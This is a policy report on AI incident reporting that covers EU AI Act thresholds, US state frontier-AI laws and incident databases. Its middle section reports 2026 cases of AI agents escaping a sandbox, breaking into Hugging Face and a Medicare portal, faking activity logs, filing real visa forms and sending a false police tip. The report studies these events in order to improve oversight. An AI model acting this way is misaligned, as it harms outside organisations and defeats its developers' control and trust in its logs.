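In the invented chat product from the first table, a few errors about medicines did more harm than all the errors that killed plants. Errors in conversations with people in crisis could too. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If the same share of the product's 50,000 uncaught monthly errors occurred in such messages, there would be 25 of these errors a month. If one in 1,000 of them contributed to a death, counted as $10 million of harm, the product's expected harm would rise from $100,000 to $350,000 a month.

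A company could instead try to identify vulnerable users and treat them differently. This is hard because such users are rare. If a classifier recognised 90% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million by mistake. Only about one flag in eight would be right. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find enough real cases.

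The right threshold depends on what the system does after it flags a conversation. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, so that threshold can be low. Alerting a parent or another contact exposes a private conversation and could put some teenagers at risk at home. An alert therefore needs stronger evidence, which means the system will miss some real emergencies.

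Making the model less sycophantic for everyone avoids part of this problem, because the company doesn't have to work out who is ill. Few users would lose much if a chatbot stopped praising bad business plans or agreeing that the neighbours are spies. It is harder to set one rule for everyone on creative writing about suicide. Transluce found that recent models would still help with it when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Refusing all such requests would protect some of these users, but would also turn away novelists and people who write about suicide to cope with a loss.

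## The European Union's test for a serious incident

The European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024, mostly sorts products by what their makers intend them for, whereas California's law on companion chatbots covers products because of what they can do. The Act also requires companies to report serious incidents. In July 2025, only the EU and China had such a requirement for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the Act's duties before they took effect.

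### One model in several legal categories

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. This purpose largely determines whether the system is "high-risk", the category that carries most of the Act's duties. Under the amended text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under EU product safety law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, credit scoring, emergency patient triage and safety components of the electricity supply.

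A single general-purpose model can therefore end up in products with very different duties:

| Product built on the model | Intended use | High-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening app | Advice on plants | No |
| General chatbot | Conversation and help with writing | No |
| Hospital billing assistant | Drafting invoices | No |
| Recruitment tool | Filtering job applications | Yes |
| Emergency department tool | Ranking patients by urgency | Yes |
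| Control room tool | Preventing overloads on the grid | Yes |

The makers of the first three products still have a few duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI.

A provider can also decide for itself that a system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list, for example because the system only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human decision. The provider must document this judgement and register the system. A national authority can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

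A European version of Genie, the software that reviews outage requests in California, would be a borderline case. Under a 2026 amendment, software is not a safety component if it serves only non-safety purposes, such as efficiency or user assistance, but it is one if its failure would endanger health and safety. The vendor could describe the product as a way to save staff time, and an authority could reply that one missed conflict between two outages might black out a town. The classification depends on the consequences of failure as well as on the vendor's description.

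The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can add uses to Annex III. When it does, it has to consider how widely people use a system, whether a person can override it, how vulnerable the affected people are and whether the outcome is reversible. These are much the same factors as in the multiplication at the start of this report, but the Commission weighs them for a whole category of use rather than for a particular hospital. It can only add uses within the eight areas Annex III already lists, none of which obviously covers companion chatbots.

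The Act leaves another threshold to the provider. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must judge that the remaining risks are acceptable and must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The Act gives no figures, so the provider of a triage tool decides how many emergencies the tool may miss, unless a technical standard or another law sets a limit.

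### When a hospital becomes the provider

The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system. A patient who asks a chatbot for advice at home is neither, because the Act exempts personal use.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it does one of three things:

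- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The third case matters most for general-purpose AI. Suppose a hospital buys a general chatbot to draft letters and then sets it up to rank patients in the emergency department. The hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes over the duties to test it, document it and report serious incidents. The company that sold the chatbot is no longer the provider of that system, but it must cooperate with the hospital and tell it about "known limitations and failure modes".

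That duty does not apply if the company has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. OpenAI's warning against using Whisper in high-risk domains had little effect on the people who downloaded it. In Europe, a similar sentence in a chatbot's terms could relieve the seller of any duty to help a hospital that ignored it, so most sellers of general-purpose systems have good reason to include one. The developer of the underlying model would still have to give documentation to companies that build on it, though some models with published weights are exempt.

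Informal use is harder to classify. If nurses type patients' symptoms into the chatbot they use for letters, the hospital has not configured anything. An authority would have to decide whether tolerating the habit amounts to changing the system's purpose.

### Four harms and three deadlines

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it causes one of four harms, whether directly or indirectly:

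- a death, or serious damage to someone's health;
- a disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is almost the same as the OECD's. Article 73 adds reporting deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

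| Serious incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement" affecting people in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The reporting deadlines are outer limits. The provider has to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or probably did, and it can send an incomplete report first. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the incident happened. That authority has seven days to take appropriate measures.

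The provider must then investigate and correct the fault. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, the provider must inform the authority first. This requirement protects the kind of evidence that Nabla's tool destroyed when it erased its recordings. It need not delay an urgent repair much, because the provider does not need the authority's approval.

Deployers have a separate duty that applies even if nobody has been hurt. If a hospital has reason to think that a high-risk system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions, it must notify the provider and the authority and suspend use.

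If a nurse catches an overdose before it causes harm, the near miss is not a serious incident. But if it suggests that the tool is dangerous, the hospital has to report it and stop using the tool. Stopping disrupts the hospital's work far more than reporting does. Because the same finding triggers both duties, the hospital has a reason to conclude that one caught error reveals no wider risk, which would free it from both.

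### The Commission's draft tests

Many terms in the definition are vague or undefined, and industry has criticized this (DLA Piper, 2025). The Act required the Commission to publish guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission released a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The draft is visibly unfinished, with several lists of examples ending in empty brackets.

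*Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* sets a broad test for serious harm to health, which can include a life-threatening illness, a hospital stay, a longer stay than planned, or a temporary impairment of a bodily function. A night in hospital after a wrong dose would probably qualify. Under the US rules for medical devices, the same night would count only if the patient's life was in danger or the treatment prevented permanent damage. The draft also includes psychological illness that impairs day-to-day functioning. Psychosis worsened by a chatbot could meet this test, but the maker would have to report it under Article 73 only if the chatbot was a high-risk system.

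For property, the Commission asks whether the damage prevents the owner from using the item for its intended purpose. The cost of the damage is not decisive, but it should exceed 5% of the purchase price. For a transformer that cost €10 million, the minimum is €500,000, so damage of €400,000 would fall below it. The death of a €20 house plant would exceed the minimum. The draft avoids treating the plant as serious damage by adding that seriousness should generally take account of scale and monetary value, and a gardening app is not a high-risk system anyway. A percentage still seems a poor measure of severity, because large losses on expensive equipment are less likely to qualify than small losses on cheap equipment.

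The draft raises the threshold for reporting infringements of fundamental rights. The Act refers to any infringement of the relevant obligations, without the word "serious", but the Commission would require reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale, such as a recruitment tool that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that required no action. That concern is reasonable, but a company that found one unlawful rejection might not have to report it, even though that case could be the only early sign of a pattern.

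#### Indirect causation

According to the European Commission, a malfunction causes a harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in the same form without it. The malfunction can cause the harm indirectly, through a human decision. For example, if software misreads a scan and a doctor chooses the wrong treatment as a result, the software has indirectly caused any injury from that treatment.

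Another example in the draft covers omissions. A system classifies a patient as low-risk, and the doctor then misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. The example is important because most of the severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions, but it is hard to apply because someone has to judge what the doctor would have noticed without the system.

The draft counts harm as caused by an AI system only if it results from the system's intended use or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and excludes harm due to unexpected user errors. If the instructions tell doctors to check every result, a provider could argue that a doctor who failed to do so caused the harm. The better answer is that people are well known to rely on software, so a missed check is foreseeable. But the provider is the first to judge what caused an incident, and an authority may never learn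 of one that the provider attributes to the user.

#### Irreversible disruption

A disruption of infrastructure counts as a serious incident only if it is both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of serious disruption include a threat to life, the destruction of key infrastructure and disruption of social and economic activities. A disruption may be irreversible if it requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, contaminates soil or water, or permanently disables a power substation that would take years to replace. If the provider can't tell within two days whether a disruption meets both conditions, it should send an initial report.

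The two-hour, 400 MW outage from the control room example would probably be serious but not irreversible, because the protective equipment saved the line and engineers restored the supply. If the overload had destroyed a transformer with a long delivery time, the outage might have been both serious and irreversible. If someone who depended on a ventilator at home had died, the death would have counted separately, and the reporting deadline would have been ten days.

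Even the destroyed transformer might not require a report under the AI Act, because the Commission's draft contradicts itself. In one passage, the Commission writes that a severe disruption reported under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, is also a serious incident under the AI Act if the disruption is irreversible and an AI system caused it. In another, it writes that providers of AI systems for electricity, water, gas, heating and similar services report only infringements of fundamental rights. It reasons that NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, a law on protecting essential services, already cover these sectors.

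The Act's own exemption is narrower than the one in that second passage, because it covers only providers that are themselves subject to equivalent reporting duties. A utility that builds its own AI tool would usually meet this condition, but a software company that sells one to utilities might not. If the Commission kept the broader exemption, the company that made a faulty tool could have no duty to report it.

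European authorities would probably still hear about the outage from the utility. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive gives critical utilities 24 hours to report incidents that significantly disrupt an essential service or could do so, even if the disruption is reversible. But as with the US grid rules, the authorities might learn that a town lost power but not that an AI model had invented a limit.

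### Medical devices report to another authority

Under Article 73, the maker of an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, has to report only infringements of fundamental rights. It reports deaths and injuries under the EU's medical device regulations instead. This is meant to avoid two reports about the same death. The device regulations also define an incident broadly, to include inadequate information from the maker and mistakes caused by a confusing design.

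Suppose an app sold for triage tells a man with severe asthma to stay at home, and he dies. The maker reports his death to the device authority. If the app also turns out to rate women's symptoms as less urgent than men's across thousands of cases, the maker reports that under the AI Act. As in the US, the maker of a general chatbot that gave the man the same advice might not have to report his death.

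Under this division, people who understand medical products review the death, but the AI authorities get little information about one of the most dangerous uses of AI. Other sectors have similar exemptions. Banks report many incidents under financial rules, and cars and aircraft are almost entirely outside the Act. The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group as cars and aircraft, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, so the draft guidance is out of date where it lists machinery among the products covered by Article 73.

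### The separate duty on model developers

Article 55 applies to developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets the criteria, and the Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative. The duty applies to the model regardless of what products other companies build with it.

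These developers must track and document serious incidents. They must report the incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The Commission has published a form for these reports and said that submitting one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

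Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days, and the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies both a definition and deadlines. As published in July 2025, it gives developers two days to send a first report about a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death, and 15 days for an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to health, property or the environment. These three deadlines match those for high-risk systems. The Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights.

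Signing the Code is voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with Article 55, but it has to show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

The Act is weak on how a developer would learn about harm in someone else's product. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must inform the system's provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authority. The Act does not require it to inform the developer of the underlying model. The system's provider may tell the developer, especially if it wants the fault fixed, and a contract could require it to. Otherwise the developer may have to rely on complaints, news reports and its own records.

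### When the duties start

The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original start date for most high-risk rules. It delayed them by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by 12 months for regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model developers, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 |
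| Article 73, and the Commission's powers to enforce developers' duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Classification and duties for high-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Classification and duties for high-risk products | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment postponed the sections that define high-risk systems and set out most of their providers' and deployers' duties. It did not postpone Article 73, which is in a different chapter and already applies. But Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so the most natural reading is that providers will have nothing to report under it until December 2027. The rules on when a deployer becomes a provider, and on when a hospital has to suspend a system, take effect at the same time as the high-risk classification. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), whose timeline was updated in October 2026.

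Until 2 December 2027, a hospital in the EU can use a general-purpose model to rank emergency patients without triggering the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Other laws may still apply, including medical device law if the tool counts as a device.

### One fault spread over many hospitals

Once all the rules apply, reports will follow two main routes. Providers of high-risk systems will report to national authorities, and developers of the most capable models will report to the AI Office. Under a 2026 amendment, a company that makes both the model and the high-risk system will usually report to the AI Office about both. Exceptions include medical devices and critical infrastructure.

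Neither route guarantees that anyone will notice a fault that does a little damage in many places. Suppose 200 hospitals use triage tools built on the same model, and each misses an average of five cases of sepsis a year. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. A new version of the model raises the average to six. (All these figures are invented.)

| Who looks at the records | Expected cases before | Expected cases after | Typical variation by chance |
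|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 5 | 6 | About 2 |
| A vendor with 40 hospitals | 200 | 240 | About 14 |
| Someone with records from all 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | About 32 |

If cases occur independently, the typical variation is the square root of the number expected before the change. A single hospital has no reason to suspect the model, because one extra case is well within the normal range. The vendor might be suspicious, but could blame a bad winter. Only someone with records from all 200 hospitals would see an increase of more than six times the typical variation.

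The Act requires each provider to monitor its own system and analyse data from deployers, which would help the vendor with 40 hospitals. It doesn't require vendors to compare their results. The model's developer may have many of the model's answers but usually doesn't know which patients had sepsis.

The Commission is in the best position to combine the evidence, since national authorities must immediately notify it of every serious incident reported to them. But a case reaches the authorities only if someone has already linked the harm to an AI system, and in this example no hospital would make that link. If the triage tools are medical devices, reports of the deaths go to device authorities instead. Even with a complete set of reports, the Commission could identify the common cause only if they included the underlying model and its version.

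The Act's concept of a widespread infringement comes closest to covering such cases. It includes unlawful practices by one company that harm people's collective interests in at least three EU countries at once. But under its draft guidance, the Commission would require a report only if the infringement was already a serious incident. The EU's financial rules deal with this better because they make firms group incidents with the same root cause.

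The AI Office's knowledge of incidents is incomplete even where the law already applies. OpenAI informed the Office in 2026 after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a news report that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents had occurred and where they had affected the EU. Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament warned that the most demanding rules rely on developers' own declarations and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

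## AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

The break-in that OpenAI reported to the AI Office was one of several in 2026 in which AI agents entered computer systems without permission. Most of the agents were trying to finish a test or a task, and nobody had told them to leave the systems they were working in. The agents failed in much the same way each time, but the possible damage depended on which systems they entered. US state laws on advanced AI did not clearly require the developers to report any of these events.

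### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from attacking computers and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents escaped, guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, might store the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal".

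According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They obtained login credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. An unreleased research prototype did most of this, and a model called GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

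Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without help, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports. It announced the attack on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, contacted Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July.

### Medicare, Gemini and the visa forms

Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, report that OpenAI discovered the breach a month before it told the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its investigation.

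Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests (Fortune, 2026).

In one case that involved no hacking, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

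| Target | What the agents reached or did | How the case came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Credentials, internal data and private code | Hugging Face detected it | OpenAI told Hugging Face 1 day after noticing, 9 days after the break-in began |
| Medicare statistics portal | Entered a government portal | OpenAI discovered it | OpenAI told the government a month after discovery |
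| Three companies (Gemini) | Entered the companies' systems | Google disclosed it when a newspaper asked | Nearly two months before the public knew |
| US visa form | Filed 20 incomplete applications | Anthropic reported it | More than four months from the first applications to public disclosure |
| Philadelphia police | Sent a false tip | Anthropic detected it | About two months before Anthropic noticed, then a short time before it told the police |

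These delays start from different points, so they can't be used to rank the companies. In the Philadelphia case, most of the time passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, and a rule giving developers 72 hours from discovery would not have shortened that part. In the Medicare case, OpenAI already knew, and the same rule would have shortened the delay by about four weeks.

The known harm was mostly small. Fischer and Presta write that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. This was partly luck, because an agent that ignores the limits of its task could also end up in a database of patients' records or a control room, where it would be much more dangerous than in a statistics portal. A severity rating based only on the outcome would put the visa forms close to the dead house plant, but they are more worrying than that as evidence about how the model behaves.

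### What California, New York and Illinois count

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
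- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do at least one of the following in the incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; or do something that would be murder, assault,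 extortion or theft if a person did it.

These definitions set a much lower threshold for injuries than for financial losses. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report the incident if one person broke a finger, but not if the model stole $900 million and hurt nobody, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta, but set shorter deadlines.

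| Law | Usual deadline | Who receives the report | Reporting duty starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | A new state office | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 1 January 2027 |

California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Illinois Senate Democrats say their state's law also has a 24-hour deadline. Illinois is also the first state to require independent audits of AI developers, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

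A deadline also depends on what starts the clock. In California, the clock starts when the incident is discovered. In New York, it starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Under that wording, a developer that investigated for a month before reaching a conclusion, as OpenAI did in the Australian case, could still meet a 72-hour deadline.

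The penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states define a large frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine would be less than 0.2% of any such developer's revenue.

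### Why the Hugging Face case fell below California's line

Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The reason is in the definition.

| What SB 53 requires | What happened at Hugging Face | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury | No death or injury | No |
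| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or losses above $1 billion | The agents evaded control and carried out a cyberattack, but the published accounts describe nothing close to this much harm | No |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no death or injury followed | No |
| Deception of the developer, outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | Some agents faked parts of their activity logs during a hacking test | Debatable |

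The deception clause offers the best argument for reporting the incident because it is the only clause that doesn't depend on harm. Mission Local describes the faked logs, citing an investigation by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not whether agents would deceive OpenAI, so on a narrow reading the exclusion would not apply.

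The developer would still need to conclude that the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get test answers, not to hurt anyone. A critic could respond that models able to escape a sandbox and break into a well-defended company have shown the skills that a catastrophic cyberattack would require. The law leaves the developer to judge first what the event reveals.

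Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed it but have since called for a stronger SB 53. Newsom's office responded that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review that the law requires covers the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, not the definition of a critical safety incident.

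Even a reportable incident might not have become public, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The public learned about the Hugging Face case because both companies chose to disclose it.

### OpenAI's notice to the European Union

OpenAI also notified the EU's AI Office. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, the Commission has said these include cybersecurity breaches, although its guidance isn't binding.

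Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the hack, partly because they disagree about its severity. Fischer and Presta argue that it may fall outside the Act's definition because it caused none of the four harms listed there. Bastians and Herbosch consider it reportable. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft tests for serious harm apply only to high-risk systems, so they don't settle the matter.

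The other issue is whether the Act covers a model that is still in the laboratory. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that did most of the hacking. This exclusion would be a large gap, because developers often test their most capable models before release and with safeguards switched off. The voluntary Code of Practice partly fills it, since its reporting commitments cover a model's whole life cycle, according to act legal. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, which weakens the argument that the incident concerned only an unreleased prototype.

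OpenAI sent the Commission a report about an incident in May in which thousands of its agents allegedly took control of a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But the company filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which broke that story, notes that the law is not entirely clear on how serious an incident must be to require a report.

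#### An investigation that has not formally opened

The AI Office has so far used only its mildest enforcement power, the request for information, on OpenAI and Anthropic, though several news reports describe it as investigating them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Act gives the Office three such powers, arranged in order of severity. The Office sent the requests after judging the documents that the two companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

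In early December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then act without first proving that the hack was a serious incident.

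### The case for counting near misses

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the think tank GovAI, recommends that governments require developers to report near misses, as well as incidents that occur during training, testing and internal use. Kara argues that important safety failures can otherwise occur without triggering any duty to report them or to share what investigators learn.

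Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the states' definition. Rules that apply only after confirmed harm don't cover the events before it, and Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that covers near misses.

A lower harm threshold for reporting would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which did real harm. Catching the warning signs at OpenAI in the weeks before would have required a near-miss rule, because they had not yet hurt any outside company, as far as OpenAI's report shows. The table applies a hypothetical near-miss rule, with New York's or California's deadline, to three of those warnings.

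| When | What OpenAI's staff found | What OpenAI did | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Let training continue | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June | Agents probing the research network | Let the test run continue | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator-level control of an internal service | Took the service offline and restarted tests on 7 July | 8 July | 20 July |

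The agents began compromising Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. All three reports would have been due before then under a 72-hour deadline, but only the report on the May events under a 15-day deadline.

The duty to file a report would have made someone at OpenAI decide how serious the event was. The company admits that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time. A report would not necessarily have prevented the attack, however. OpenAI had the information and the power to stop the tests, and its on-call staff decided on 27 June that they did not need to. A state agency that received a form three days later might not have acted either.

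The main objection to a low threshold is that it would flood the authorities with reports. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the state did not mean SB 53 to cover every security breach at an AI company. The European Commission gave a similar reason for narrowing reports on fundamental rights. The concern is legitimate because developers run huge numbers of tests, some of them meant to provoke bad behaviour.

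The number of reports would depend on what counts as one event. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found the improvised message board they used to communicate. If OpenAI had filed a report on each agent and an official took two hours to read each one (an invented figure), the reading would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Grouping the agents by the underlying fault, as the EU's financial rules require, would reduce this to a handful of reports.

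The objection is also weaker for model developers than for hospitals. Thousands of hospitals could each report a caught overdose every week, but only a few companies train frontier models. A near-miss rule limited to those companies, with related events grouped together, seems manageable. The rule would still need to exclude failed attempts that had no realistic prospect of harm, or developers would have to report every time a sandbox worked as intended.

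Reports are also limited by the scope of the investigations behind them. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examine the Hugging Face incident, but only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. According to Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response had been. Kara recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and rules on what data developers must preserve.

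### Federal plans in autumn 2026

No federal law clearly requires US companies to report these break-ins, according to Fischer and Presta. In the autumn the White House began building a reporting system without such a law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, promising four layers of controls and audits. In October the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must report incidents immediately and act quickly to repair the damage. It put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process, as Hoefer reports.

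A day later, CISA, the National Security Agency and NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology) published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and so compromises the measures its operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. An event counts even if it affects no one outside the company, but it generally doesn't count if an attacker manipulated the agent into it.

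This threshold is very different from California's. The Hugging Face break-in would count as a control incident, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications probably would too. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over an internal service would probably count even if they had never reached Hugging Face. The word "significant" leaves the developer some room to decide what counts.

The guidance also covers near misses, which it defines as events that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. Developers can share information about both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. The guidance says they should keep tamper-resistant logs, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before they restart a system. These recommendations would address several of the weaknesses Kara identified, but developers can ignore them, and it is unclear what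 the task force could do to a company that failed to disclose an incident.

Hoefer also points out that a candid report may describe which safeguards failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. California's attorney general is already investigating the Hugging Face hack. Kara suggests trying out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and honestly. Illinois will instead send each report directly to its attorney general, which may help the state enforce its law but gives companies a reason to write as little as possible.

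## How incident databases rate severity

Few laws yet require anyone to report AI failures, so most of what the public knows about them comes from the news. The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect news stories about AI harm. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of the harm in the AIID's entries.

### Where the entries come from

Volunteers submit material to the AIID, mostly news articles. Editors at a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, review the submissions and group those about the same event. They accept any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that only 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions.

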